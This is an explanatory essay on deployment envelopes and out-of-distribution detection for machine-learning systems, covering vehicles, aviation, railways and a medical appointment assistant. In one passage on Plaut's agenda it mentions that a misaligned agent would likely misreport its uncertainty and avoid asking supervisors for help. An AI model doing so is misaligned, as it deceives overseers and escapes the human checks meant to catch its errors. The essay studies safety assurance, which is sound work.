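# Recognizing the edge of a deployment envelope as a generalization problem

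## What is a deployment envelope, and what is it meant to guarantee?

A deployment envelope is the set of situations in which a system is approved to operate, usually because its developers tested it there. A driverless shuttle may be approved for one fixed route in daylight, and a camera that inspects welds for parts at a certain angle under a certain light. Nobody has claimed that the system works outside the envelope. It may work there, but there is no evidence either way, so the system is supposed to stop, call a person or fall back on something simpler.

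Envelopes matter more with machine learning, because engineers fit the program to examples instead of writing out its rules. An inspector therefore has no written specification that shows what the program will do with an unfamiliar input. One way around this is to restrict where the program runs, but then something has to detect when the system has reached the edge of the envelope.

### Generalization and distribution shift

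A program trained on examples is useful only if it gives the right output on new inputs. This ability is called generalization, and developers usually measure its mildest degree. They set aside part of their data, train on the rest, and count the errors on the part they set aside. This procedure relies on the assumption that the data in training, testing and use all come from the same distribution (roughly, that the same kinds of input turn up equally often in all three). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls this the "closed-world assumption".

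A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system receives in use and those it was trained on. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. In their notation, the probability of the inputs, p(x), changes, while the probability of each label given the input, p(y|x), stays the same. A pedestrian at night is still a pedestrian, but the image is darker and has less contrast. This is called a covariate shift, and its causes are often ordinary, such as a blurred lens, more rain than the designers planned for, or a software module that treats Fahrenheit readings as Celsius. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes in lighting, weather or sensors from "semantic" shifts, which affect the content itself, as when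 new kinds of object appear or familiar objects interact in odd ways.

In either case, the error rate from the held-back data is no longer evidence of how well the model will perform. A model with a low error rate by day could have almost any error rate by night. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) writes in its concept paper on machine learning that the main challenges are gaining enough confidence that trained models will generalize to unseen operational data and that they will be robust in all foreseeable conditions.

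### The proposal

Developers can respond by trying to make the system generalize further, or they can keep it away from situations where it may not generalize. Guidance from the University of York describes the second approach for vehicles. The vehicle operates safely within defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by bringing itself to a condition of minimum risk. If developers cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough within the conditions they first chose, they may have to narrow those conditions.

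That last provision explains much of the proposal's appeal. Since nobody can test a car on every road in the world, a developer can instead narrow the claim to what the tests cover.

A system with a deployment envelope has three components. The task model does the job inside the envelope. The boundary detector decides whether an input lies inside, and can be a rule, a separate model or the task model itself. The fallback is whatever happens after the detector places an input outside. Abstention means declining to answer or act on an input.

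### From roads to aircraft and railways

Engineers call a stated envelope an operational design domain, or ODD. DGITM (2022), a directorate of the French transport ministry, traces the term to a definition attempted by the US Department of Transportation in 2016. The standards body SAE then drew on that attempt for the 2018 edition of J3016, its classification of driving automation. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a British vocabulary entry, takes its wording from that edition: an ODD is the "operating conditions under which" a driving automation system, or one of its features, "is specifically designed to function". A note adds that the conditions can concern environment, geography and time of day, or require that certain traffic or road characteristics be present or absent. Standardland's *ODD* entry gives two typical examples. One is a feature for slow traffic on access-controlled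 motorways, in fair weather and on well-maintained roads. The other is a vehicle that keeps to a mapped area, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour.

ISO, the international standards organization, has since published ISO 34503:2023, a standard for writing such descriptions. It sorts the conditions into static and dynamic attributes. Its catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*, adds that the ODD is unlimited for a level 5 system, the highest level of driving automation, which means the car can go anywhere. Below level 5, every safety claim applies only within a stated envelope.

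European law gives the envelope legal force. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the manufacturer of a fully automated vehicle sets the ODD conditions, and the 2022 text defines unreasonable risk by comparison with a manually driven vehicle in similar situations within the ODD. The vehicle must recognize the boundaries of its ODD, anticipate exits and respond when a condition is no longer met. When it reaches a boundary, it must perform a "minimal risk manoeuvre", slowing to a standstill in the safest place possible. Approval therefore rests on the claims that the vehicle drives well within its ODD and can tell when it is about to leave it.

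UN News (2026) reported in June that a United Nations forum had adopted global rules requiring automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver, as shown in simulation, track tests and real-world trials. The rules are not yet binding. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) opened a six-month period in which objections from more than a fifth of the contracting parties would block them.

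Aviation borrowed the term "operational design domain" (ODD) but applies it to the bounded part of an aircraft system that contains the trained model. EASA's definition, as Dario and colleagues quote it, covers the conditions under which this part, "a given AI/ML constituent", functions as intended. EASA also defines an "operational domain" for the whole system. The ODD is finer-grained because engineers use it to choose training data and, later, to monitor the data that arrive in flight. In a paper on its approach to AI in aviation, EASA describes assurance as evidence that a system performs its function safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain".

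How to write an aviation ODD is less settled. Werner (2025), in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications*, found that EASA prescribes no format and adapted the road standard, ISO 34503, into a tabular language. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, start from the data, whereas car makers develop an ODD from driving scenarios. It is harder to show that an ODD is complete, as EASA asks applicants to do in its guidelines. Stefani (2026) objects that an ODD is often just a list, with a wide gap between the list and any practical demonstration of coverage.

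Railways came last. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues at the train maker Alstom report in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the industry so far uses AI only where safety does not depend on it. They take their definition from a 2025 German specification, DIN DKE SPEC 99004, which ties the ODD to "a given AI system" with no mention of driving. One of the ten purposes it lists for an ODD is "limit detection", which means helping developers work out which sensors or data they need to tell whether the system is inside or outside its expected conditions. The Alstom group would like the practice adopted in every application of AI.

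### A language model with a narrow job

Developers who build on language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, often do something similar without using the term. A general-purpose model can write verse, translate a contract and explain a tax form. A company that wants it for one job typically gives it written instructions that name the job, connects it to the few tools it needs, and tests it on examples. The instructions and tests amount to an envelope, though few companies write it out as a car maker must.

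A medical practice might install an appointment assistant that patients message in ordinary English. The assistant can book, move or cancel appointments, and the developers have tested it on several thousand messages of these three kinds. Everything else is supposed to go to a receptionist.

The edge of the envelope is harder to see for the assistant than for the car. The assistant's underlying model learned from text of nearly every kind, so it replies just as fluently to requests outside the envelope that nobody tested. The tests and the approval set the assistant's envelope, and they cover a far narrower range than the training data.

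### Construction, measurement, judgment

Envelopes have edges of three quite different kinds, and most real ones mix them.

A system's design can enforce some edges of its deployment envelope. A geofence, a digital boundary on a map, can keep a shuttle on its route because the route planner contains no other roads. If the medical practice replaced free text with a form that has three buttons and a calendar, users could not make out-of-scope requests, such as asking for a poem. In both cases, the designer has removed the inputs that fall outside the envelope, so there are none for a detector to recognize.

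Other edges are limits on measured quantities, such as speed, rainfall, light intensity and time of day, and the detector compares each measurement with its limit. The ODD for the weld inspection that Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe is almost entirely of this kind. The image must fall within a set range of brightness, and the part may be rotated by up to 30 degrees either way and sit up to 5 millimetres out of place. The sensor can fail, and someone may have set the wrong limit, but an inspector can check the rule by reading it.

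The remaining edges require judging whether a case is the kind the developers tested, which no instrument can measure. Even the clear-cut examples from driving require some of this judgment. The European Commission's list of conditions that a vehicle must recognize includes rain and time of day, but also lane markings and road category, which a vision system has to assess by interpreting a scene. The motorway feature in Standardland's entry needs roads that are in good repair and not under construction, and roadworks vary widely.

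Lefebvre Renard and colleagues call it feasible to detect when inputs differ from the boundaries in the operational design domain (ODD) and from the training data, while Hodge and colleagues write that knowing when a system has left its ODD "is not simple in complex environments". Both can be right, since detecting a rotated weld requires measurement, while recognizing a strange street scene requires judgment. Machine learning is most in demand for the cases that require judgment. As Dario and colleagues observe, engineers mostly turn to learned models because they cannot fully specify the domain.

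### Two ways for the detector to be wrong

A false acceptance occurs when the detector treats an input from outside the envelope as inside it, so the task model acts on a case that no test results cover. A false rejection is the reverse error, and it triggers an unnecessary fallback, such as a shuttle halting for a plastic bag or a patient waiting for a receptionist to make an ordinary booking. Either error is easy to avoid if the other doesn't matter. A detector that rejects every input never makes a false acceptance, but nobody would pay for a system that always falls back.

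The two rates also show what an envelope can guarantee. Let *q* be the fraction of inputs that fall outside the envelope, *a* the fraction of those that the detector wrongly accepts, and *r* the fraction of those wrongly accepted inputs on which the task model fails. Failures on wrongly accepted inputs then make up a fraction *q* × *a* × *r* of all inputs. Testing inside the envelope estimates the failure rate there but not *r*, which could be close to 1. The guarantee therefore depends on keeping *q* × *a* small.

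Suppose the medical practice receives 1,000 messages a day, 20 of them fall outside the envelope, and the detector accepts one outside message in ten. Two messages a day then reach the task model without any evidence that it can handle them. If the detector wrongly rejects one inside message in twenty, it also sends 49 patients a day with ordinary requests to the receptionist. These figures are invented, and the practice would have to measure the real ones. Counting false acceptances requires a set of outside messages to test on, and somebody has to decide which messages to include.

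### Three messages

The assistant receives three messages that its developers did not test.

(a) A request for a poem has nothing to do with appointments, so almost any detector should catch it. Missing it would do the practice little harm.

(b) *An ordinary booking in a language the developers never tested.* The task is inside the envelope, but the language is outside it. A language-identification program can detect this, so the edge is close to being measurable. The underlying model may well handle the message correctly, but it may also confuse two dates, and the developers have no test results showing how often that happens.

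(c) *A request to move Thursday's appointment to next week, from a patient who mentions in passing some chest pain since the weekend.*

Message (c) is the hard case. It is in English, it asks for one of the three tested actions, and most of its words could have come from the test set. The assistant can carry out the request without error, and nothing in the calendar will look wrong afterwards. But chest pain can be a sign of a heart attack, and a competent receptionist would do more than move the appointment. The half-sentence about chest pain puts the message outside the envelope because it greatly affects what should happen next, even though it is irrelevant to the task as the developers defined it.

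The easier kinds of edge help little here. A form with three buttons would keep out the poem, but if it has a box for "reason for change", a patient can still mention chest pain there. A rule that searches for the words "chest pain" works for this message because somebody thought of it. It misses the patient who describes a tight feeling and a heavy left arm, and it stops the patient whose note says that the chest pain clinic has already discharged her. To sort these messages properly, a detector needs some grasp of why the symptom matters, which is part of what the assistant would need to handle the message well.

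The detector may face only part of the generalization problem. To deal with message (c), the assistant would have to ask about symptoms, judge the urgency and possibly tell the patient to call an ambulance. To pass the message to the receptionist, the detector only has to judge that it is not a plain rescheduling request. The case for deployment envelopes depends on that difference, and its strength depends on two questions. Is recognizing the edge easier to learn than behaving well beyond it? And is it easier to verify, so that someone can establish before deployment that the detector will work on messages nobody has thought of?

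## Why does recognizing the edge require generalization?

If a system stays inside its tested envelope, its task model never acts on unfamiliar inputs, so it doesn't have to generalize to them. But something still has to tell those inputs from familiar ones, and there is a simple argument that this step depends on generalization too.

1. Developers restrict a system to an envelope because they cannot foresee every situation it might meet.
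2. They build the boundary detector from a finite number of examples or rules.
3. The inputs that the detector most needs to catch are ones that nobody listed.
4. A correct verdict on an unlisted input extrapolates, meaning that it goes beyond the examples and beyond the cases that the rule-writers had in mind.

If these premises hold, restriction moves the reliance on generalization from the task model to the detector, and does not remove it.

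### How well the premises hold

Developers who could train and test a system on every possible situation would need no envelope. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a 2026 research agenda, Benjamin Plaut argues that covering every situation is impossible in sufficiently general environments. The world keeps changing, so a system may meet a situation that could not have occurred during its training. Christensen, Köster and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center make a similar point from engineering in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026). They note that the allowed range of a single quantity is often obvious, but the ways quantities depend on one another, for instance through the weather, are almost impossible to define in advance.

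Some edges exclude situations that the developer foresaw. A car maker may exclude snow because it tested the car in snow and the car drove badly. It can then train a snow detector on pictures of snow. The argument applies only to the part of the edge that guards against situations the developer did not foresee.

The premise about finite examples and rules is hard to dispute, but it proves less than it seems to, because a finite rule can sort infinitely many inputs. A limit of 25 miles an hour classifies every possible speed, including speeds at which nobody has tested the vehicle. Whether it classifies them correctly depends on whether higher speeds are the dangerous ones, which the person who wrote the rule settled by reasoning about braking distances. So a rule also involves generalization, but a person did it beforehand and other people can check the reasoning.

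I would put least weight on the third premise as it stands, were it not for what it implies about remedies.

Most out-of-envelope messages to a medical practice are probably of kinds that anyone would list, such as requests for prescriptions or questions about bills, so a detector that caught only these would have a low rate of false acceptance. But developers can also handle a listed kind by writing a rule for it, adding it to the tests or training on it. They can rely only on the detector's ability to generalize when a kind is unlisted.

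Unlisted inputs can be ordinary. Plaut cites the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on a 2018 collision between a self-driving car and a pedestrian. According to the board, one cause was the car's inability to identify a pedestrian crossing outside a normal crosswalk. People cross roads that way every day. A list of situations can omit an event because it is rare or because the people who wrote the list were focused on other things.

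### Rejecting everything unfamiliar

One objection to the argument is that a detector needs no description of what lies outside the envelope, because it could learn what the inside looks like and reject everything else. A doorman with a guest list can likewise turn away anyone whose name is missing, without foreseeing who might turn up.

The guest list works because names either match or do not. Inputs to a learned system almost never match an earlier input exactly, so the detector needs a looser test of familiarity. One possible test is to accept any input that lies between the known examples, or more precisely, within their convex hull, which is the smallest region without dents that contains them all. For three points on a sheet of paper, the hull is the triangle they form.

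That test would reject nearly every new input. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue from theory and experiment that when each example consists of more than about 100 numbers, a new sample almost surely falls outside the hull. Even a small colour photograph consists of thousands of numbers. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) gives a geometric explanation. In spaces with many dimensions, most of the data sit near the boundary of the region they occupy, so each point tends to stick out from the others like a corner, even without distribution shift.

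New samples that fall outside the hull can still lie relatively close to it. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) compares real images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, with versions whose pixels are in random order. In both cases the test images fall outside the hull of the training images, but the real ones lie much closer to it. A detector can use that closeness if somebody decides how to measure it and how close is close enough.

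Choosing how to measure similarity takes knowledge of the subject. In Plaut's example, spots 3 and 3.1 millimetres wide on an X-ray probably carry a similar risk of cancer, so a detector that compares sizes would be right to treat them as alike. If the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, the detector would be wrong to do so, and a better measure would place the two spots far apart.

Every message to the appointment assistant contains a new combination of name, date and spelling. The detector has to ignore these differences but react to a mention of chest pain. The tested messages help with names because they contain so many different ones, but they help much less with symptoms. Patients give all sorts of reasons for moving an appointment, and "chest pain since the weekend" looks like another one.

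The geometry also limits what follows from the original argument. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that whether a sample lies inside the hull is a poor indicator of how well a model will generalize. If nearly every correct output in high dimensions counts as extrapolation, then extrapolating is not a particular fault in a detector. A detector should be judged by whether the developers have reason to trust it on the particular differences that put an input outside the hull.

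### Edges that need no detector

A second objection, that some edges involve no extrapolation, is correct. The argument does not apply to the shuttle's geofence or the three-button appointment form, because neither requires a judgment that could be wrong.

But a geofence only controls where the shuttle drives. A water main can still burst on the approved route, or a funeral procession can fill it. The pedestrian away from the crosswalk would have been inside any geofence that included that street.

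Similarly, suppose the practice deletes the "reason for change" box from the form, so that patients can send only a button press and a date. The patient with chest pain presses "move" and picks next week. The software receives an ordinary input, and the practice loses its one chance to learn about the pain. The designers have prevented the unfamiliar message, but the situation that would have prompted it still occurs.

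They could go further and run the shuttle on a fenced track, or let patients book only routine check-ups. Each restriction prevents more surprises but also removes some of the usefulness that made the system worth building.

### A yes-or-no question

Even if restriction only shifts the burden of generalization to the detector, that may be progress, because the detector only has to classify an input as inside or outside the envelope, not identify why it is strange. If the fallback is harmless, the developers can set the detector to reject any input that is in doubt.

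An example from Plaut, who uses it for a slightly different purpose, illustrates this. Developers train a robot to make coffee on a worktop that holds only mugs and ingredients. In use, the robot finds a vase on the worktop. Breaking the vase might be good, bad or neutral, and the training data are consistent with all three, so no learning method could give the task model the right answer from those data. But the same data do contain evidence that a detector could use to recognize the vase as new, since every worktop in them was free of clutter.

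But a yes-or-no question can require a hard judgment. Reliably answering "Is this chess position winning for White?" takes about as much understanding of chess as playing the position well. The chest pain message may be more like the chess position than the vase. The four premises don't establish which kind of case is more common, so they leave open whether the detector's task is easier to learn or to verify.

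### The regress

Suppose the developers train a neural network as the detector. They test it and measure its error rates, but these rates hold only for inputs like those in the tests. The detector therefore needs its own envelope, and something has to recognize when an input lies outside it. If the developers train a second network to do this, that network has the same problem.

The detector also needs a wider envelope than the task model. The task model has to work only on inputs inside its envelope, but the detector must correctly classify inputs on both sides of the edge, and those outside can vary without natural limit.

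Plaut runs into this problem when he considers using one AI system to supervise another. If the supervisor misgeneralizes, he writes, "we have the same problem". Christensen and colleagues treat it as a reason to leave neural detectors out of their method. A learned detector would bring its own training and assurance problem, which "would itself require another ODD".

Hodge and colleagues accept learned detectors and treat them like any other learned component. Developers first write requirements for the detector, then gather training data and assess it for completeness, robustness, accuracy and balance. Independent testers verify the trained detector before it goes into service as a run-time monitor, and an update strategy specifies how to respond to its alerts. This is a sensible way to build a detector, but it does not end the regress. The testers can use only those inputs from outside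 the envelope that somebody has collected or imagined, so they cannot establish that the data covers inputs nobody foresaw.

### A boundary without a neural network

Christensen and colleagues instead compute the boundary from recorded data with a fixed formula. Their method applies to situations that a list of measurements can describe, such as the relative height and speed of two aircraft.

1. **Sort the records.** Engineers label each recorded situation as inside the ODD or known to be outside. They set some of the inside records apart for a later step and remove near-duplicates from the rest. Each remaining inside record becomes an "anchor".

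2. **Measure closeness to each anchor.** A function called a kernel gives every new situation *x* a score between 0 and 1 for each anchor. The score is exp(−*d*²/2), where *d* is the distance from *x* to the anchor in units of that anchor's "width". It equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 further away. Anchors with close neighbours get wide kernels, which bridge the gaps between records, while isolated anchors get narrow ones, so a single stray record cannot claim much territory.

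3. **Combine the scores.** If the scores for the individual anchors are α₁, α₂ and so on, the overall affinity is α = 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…, with one factor for each anchor. A situation one width away from a single anchor has an affinity of about 0.61. With two anchors at that distance, the affinity rises to about 0.85.

4. **Push out the known outside points.** If a situation labelled as outside has too high an affinity, the algorithm shrinks the kernel that contributes most to it, and repeats this until every such point falls below a set limit. Christensen and colleagues prove that the process always finishes.

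5. **Set the threshold.** The engineers choose how often they will tolerate a false rejection, say 10 percent of the time. The algorithm then scores the inside records set apart at the start. With 999 of them, it takes the hundredth-lowest score as the threshold, and a new situation counts as inside if its affinity is at least that high.

The last step guarantees that a future inside record has at most a 10 percent chance of falling below the threshold if it comes from the same process as the 999 records. This is because such a record is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking.

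The procedure is deterministic, and the same records produce the same boundary in any order. Christensen and colleagues point out that this is not true of neural networks. An inspector can also trace any verdict back to the anchors that produced it.

The researchers tried the method on data for an aircraft collision avoidance system. In one test, they treated every situation with at most 300 feet of vertical separation and at most 8 seconds until closest approach as outside, which left a hole in the data. They then measured how often different rules wrongly accepted new points from the hole. The convex hull accepted 54.7 percent of them. The kernel rule accepted 4.2 percent when it had no examples of outside points, and 0.55 percent after the researchers added some from the hole. The 4.2 percent result is encouraging because it shows that a rule built only from inside records can reject most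 of a region it has no examples of. But the test was easy in one respect, since the missing region was a clean gap in the quantities the rule measured.

### What the kernel rule still assumes

The rule still generalizes, because it assumes that a situation close to recorded ones is like them. That assumption fails if cancer risk jumps at 3 millimetres. The rule also depends on the engineers choosing the right measurements. If they left out icing, two situations that differ only in the ice on the wings would receive the same affinity.

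The guarantee in the final step limits only false rejections. The rule will exclude the outside points in the data, but Christensen and colleagues write that it may falsely accept unsafe regions those points do not cover. They add that the boundary follows where the data are dense rather than which conditions are safe. If pilots often flew in a dangerous condition, the records will contain it and the rule will accept it.

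Even the limit on false rejections holds only if future inputs resemble the records. The researchers compared the rule with the known ODDs of two versions of the collision avoidance system, one for vertical and one for horizontal manoeuvres. They set the threshold for at most 10 percent false rejections, but drew half of the test situations evenly from slightly enlarged parameter ranges and half from the neighbourhood of recorded ones. The rule then rejected about 41 percent of the situations inside the vertical system's ODD and 54 percent of those inside the horizontal system's. The detector itself faced a distribution shift, because the records did not cover large parts of either ODD. Its errors were mostly on the cautious side, since more than 99 percent of the situations it accepted were inside the ODD.

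The number of measurements also matters. In a synthetic test with five dimensions, the rule accepted 86.4 percent of outside points when the researchers fixed the threshold at 0.5. In a separate set of tests that included the five-dimensional case, calibrated thresholds excluded at least 93.6 percent of outside points. The synthetic tests went up to twelve dimensions, far fewer than a camera image or a patient's message has.

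### Where the regress can stop

The kernel rule suggests that developers can end the chain of detectors with a rule simple enough for people to examine directly. The rule may still be wrong about new situations, but people can see its assumptions, and no further trained component needs an envelope. This works best where a few measurements capture what matters.

An edge enforced by construction also stops the regress for the part of the envelope it covers. A person also stops it, in a practical sense. The receptionist who reads the assistant's doubtful messages has to generalize too and will sometimes be wrong, but the practice already trusts her with unforeseen cases. However, her attention is limited. Plaut argues that constant human supervision becomes impractical as the number of AI systems grows, and that people may be too slow to check every action before the system takes it.

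Developers may have to stop at some level of evidence, as Hodge and colleagues' process in effect does, and accept a detector whose performance on truly new inputs is uncertain. Adding more detectors helps only if they fail on different inputs. If two detectors each miss one in ten inputs from outside the envelope, together they will miss one in a hundred if their errors are independent, but still one in ten if they miss the same inputs. Detectors trained on the same data are likely to miss some of the same inputs.

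### Detection and caution, or better judgment

Plaut concludes that developers should accept that distribution shift is inevitable, try to detect it, and have the system act cautiously when they do. He wants to train agents to recognize when they are uncertain or in unfamiliar situations and then ask a supervisor for help. Until help arrives, the agent should do nothing or follow a safe fallback. One person could then supervise many systems, because each would ask for help only when it needed to.

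This proposal still faces the regress, since an agent can also fail to recognize that a situation is unfamiliar. Plaut acknowledges that it is an open question whether standard methods of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which flag inputs unlike the training data, in effect measure similarity in a suitable way. He also concedes that a misaligned agent, one pursuing goals its designers did not intend, would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. He responds that he intends the approach for training rather than for catching such agents after deployment. During training, developers would make the agent uncertain about its true objective, which would give it a reason to ask. If a high-stakes system would ask for more help than people can give, he thinks developers should not deploy it unless they can supervise it at least partially.

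Other developers focus more on making the system behave well in situations nobody foresaw. In January 2026, Anthropic released an updated "constitution" describing the values and behavior it wants its language model, Claude, to have. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) described the company as betting that training systems to reason about values, not just follow guardrails, will prove safer and more durable than racing to release products.

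Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* compares clear rules with cultivated judgment. Rules are more transparent and predictable, make violations easier to spot, do not rely on the good sense of whoever follows them, and make a model harder to manipulate. But they often fail to anticipate every situation, and following them rigidly can then lead to poor outcomes. Judgment can adapt to novel situations but gives up some "predictability, transparency, and evaluability". Anthropic generally favors judgment because it considers Claude capable enough to be trusted as people trust experienced professionals, and because it thinks that good judgment with a small set of well-understood rules tends to generalize better than unexplained constraints.

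The second reason, which affects how to build a detector, is that training a model to follow a narrow rule could change its behavior more broadly. Anthropic's example is a rule to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns to emotional topics. A model that learns to follow this rule even when it doesn't serve the person might come to see itself as the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about meeting people's needs, and that trait could generalize poorly. Anthropic presents this as its "present understanding". If this is right, training the appointment assistant to hand over every message that mentions the body could also change how it handles other messages.

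Anthropic combines judgment with some absolute prohibitions, which it calls hard constraints, and it grants in its announcement that such rules are more testable. It also asks Claude to give priority to not undermining human oversight, because training is imperfect and a model could have mistaken views or harmful values. It writes that clear rules make the most sense when errors would be so severe that predictability becomes critical, or when individual judgment may not be robust enough. Aviation and driving engineers write ODDs under those conditions, so the disagreement with Plaut is greater for a general-purpose assistant than for an aircraft.

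Much of that disagreement is about how often training data leaves the right action open, as it did for Plaut's robot, which had learned only from clear worktops before it met the vase. A language model has learned from many descriptions of vases and their owners, so it can probably infer that it should not break this one. But broad training cannot supply local facts, such as whether a nurse at this practice calls back patients who report symptoms. When the right action depends on such a fact, good judgment means noticing that it is missing and asking, which is the ability Plaut wants to train.

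## What exactly counts as outside?

So far, "outside the envelope" has stood for a single property of an input. In practice, the developers of a boundary detector have at least four properties to choose from:

1. Novelty: the input is unlike the data that the task model learned from.
2. Purpose: the input falls outside the job that the developers declared.
3. Error: the task model will get the input wrong.
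4. Harm: an error on the input would hurt somebody.

A detector can be good at finding one of these and poor at finding another. The three messages to the appointment assistant show how much the verdicts differ.

| Message | Novelty | Purpose | Error | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a poem | Inside: the training text is full of poems | Outside | Inside: the poem will probably be fine | Inside |
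| Booking in an untested language | Inside, if the language is common in the training text | Inside, unless the declared purpose also names the languages | Unknown | Mild: a patient may miss an appointment |
| Rescheduling, with a mention of chest pain | Inside | Inside, as the purpose is written | Inside, if only the calendar entry counts | Outside |

Only a detector for purpose clearly catches the poem, and only one for harm clearly catches the chest pain message. The novelty column compares each message with everything the underlying model learned from, but it could instead use the few thousand messages in the developers' tests. The poem and the foreign language would then both be novel, while the chest pain message would still look much like the test messages.

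Measurements also show that the targets differ. Dario and colleagues built separate monitors for purpose, novelty and error, and attached them to a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The purpose monitor compared the aircraft's position and angle with an approved landing cone. The novelty monitor flagged images with extreme values of brightness, saturation or two other simple properties. The error monitor looked for unusual values inside the network.

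The network made errors on 20.2 percent of 2,212 test images. Each monitor alone caught about a fifth of those errors, and all three together caught nearly half, so they caught largely different ones. But together they also rejected 31.1 percent of the whole test set in images that the network had handled correctly.

The purpose monitor rejected about 20 percent of the images. The network was wrong on 22 percent of those and on 20 percent of all images, so leaving the declared domain hardly made an error more likely in this test. The error rate was 21 percent among the images the novelty monitor rejected and 38 percent among those the error monitor rejected, so only the error monitor did clearly better than chance.

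### Why rarity is a poor definition

It seems natural to define an input as outside if it is improbable given the training data. For a continuous quantity, any exact value has probability zero, so statisticians use density, the probability per unit of scale near that value. A detector can estimate the density at each input and reject the input if the density is below a threshold.

*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that density-based anomaly detection can fail even when the density estimate is exactly right. This can happen even with a single variable.

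Suppose the gaps between messages to the medical practice average one hour and have the density p(*x*) = e^(−*x*), with *x* in hours. The density is about 0.905 at six minutes and 0.0067 at five hours, 134 times lower, so a density detector would flag the five-hour gap.

We can also record each gap as the fraction of gaps that are shorter, which is given by the cumulative distribution function, F(*x*) = 1 − e^(−*x*). The six-minute gap becomes 0.095 and the five-hour gap becomes 0.993. This loses no information, since the numbers can be converted back into hours. But the new values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a density of 1 throughout, because a tenth of them lie below 0.1, two tenths below 0.2, and so on.

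Transforming a variable with a function divides its density by the function's slope. The slope of the cumulative distribution function F is the density p, so transforming by F gives a new density of p(*x*)/p(*x*) = 1, whatever the original distribution. The five-hour gap is an outlier when measured in hours, but when measured by rank it has the same density as every other gap.

The value 0.993 is still close to the end of the scale, and a rule that rejects the longest 1 percent of gaps works under either description. But the rule relies on somebody's decision that long gaps are the suspicious ones. The values from 0.50 to 0.51 also make up 1 percent of gaps and have the same density.

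Le Lan and Dinh extend the result to inputs with many dimensions. For almost any continuous score that stays above some positive minimum, there is a reversible re-description of the inputs under which the density equals that score. A re-description can therefore reverse the ranking. Nobody would normally do this on purpose, but an engineer's choice of camera, file format or image size also changes the densities. In one constructed image, most pixels are near-black and a few are white. A person would pick out the white pixels as odd, but a perfect density model instead flags one shade of dark grey, because the white values fall within such a narrow range that their density matches that of the black.

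Text consists of discrete symbols, so the derivation does not carry over directly, but grouping the inputs creates a similar problem. The exact wording of almost any message to the practice is rare. "Chest pain since the weekend" counts as common if it is grouped with reasons for moving an appointment, but as rare if it is grouped with possible heart symptoms. Someone has to decide which grouping matters before the frequencies are meaningful.

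A detector can avoid this problem by dividing the density of inside inputs by the density of outside inputs, because any re-description changes both by the same factor and leaves the ratio the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which inside values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and outside values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The values 2 and −2 have the same density under the inside curve. But the density at 2 is about seven times higher under the outside curve than under the inside one, while the density at −2 is about 400 times higher under the inside curve. Rejecting both values because they are equally rare among inside inputs would therefore be a mistake. But calculating the ratio requires a description of the outside inputs, which developers lack when they worry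 about situations nobody foresaw.

### What existing detectors respond to

*ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) tests whether detectors of unfamiliar images react to new content or only to a new style. The classifiers had been trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet-1K, a standard photograph collection. For new content, the researchers gathered 31,807 photographs of 637 other categories from the same parent collection and checked them by hand, so that little except the subject would differ. For new styles, they used existing sets of sketches, artistic renditions and corrupted photographs of familiar objects.

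One study tested nine detectors on 13 networks and measured how often a detector ranked a random outside image as stranger than a random inside one. Guessing would score 50 percent. In one test, the inside images were sketches of familiar objects and the outside images were photographs of new objects. The nine detectors scored between 26.3 and 46.4 percent, so they usually ranked the sketch of a known object as stranger than the photograph of an unknown one.

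The same oversensitivity appeared when the researchers zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich. The classifier still identified the bird with 98 percent confidence. One detector had ranked the original as more familiar than 99 percent of the new-category photographs, but it ranked the zoomed version above only 61.6 percent of them. Detector scores varied with image style even on networks with random weights, which had no training data for an image to differ from. The detectors tended to classify blurred images as outside and noisy ones as inside.

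Whether a detector is wrong to react to style depends on what it is meant to detect. The simplest of the nine detectors uses only the highest probability that the classifier assigns to any category. It scored 48.0 percent on the artistic renditions when the target was new categories, and 76.1 percent on the same images when the target was anything the classifier got wrong. Flagging a rendition is a mistake under the first target, but it is correct under the second if the classifier misclassified the image.

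Li and colleagues trace such results to what the detectors measure. Some measure how far an input lies from the training data in the classifier's learned features, and others measure how uncertain the classifier is about the label. Neither quantity necessarily changes when an input comes from outside the training distribution. For example, a classifier can learn to separate airplanes, cats and trucks without learning what distinguishes cats from dogs. When Li and colleagues tested such a classifier on dogs, a feature-based detector scored 0.537, where guessing would score 0.5.

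Across 14 larger networks, with each detector's threshold set to accept 95 percent of inside images, detectors based on label uncertainty wrongly accepted more than 60 percent of outside images on average. In a language test, a model that judged whether one sentence follows from another treated over 92 percent of examples from two other datasets as inside. This result may be less serious than it sounds, because one of those datasets contains the same kind of question about different sentences, and accepting an example does no damage if the model answers it correctly.

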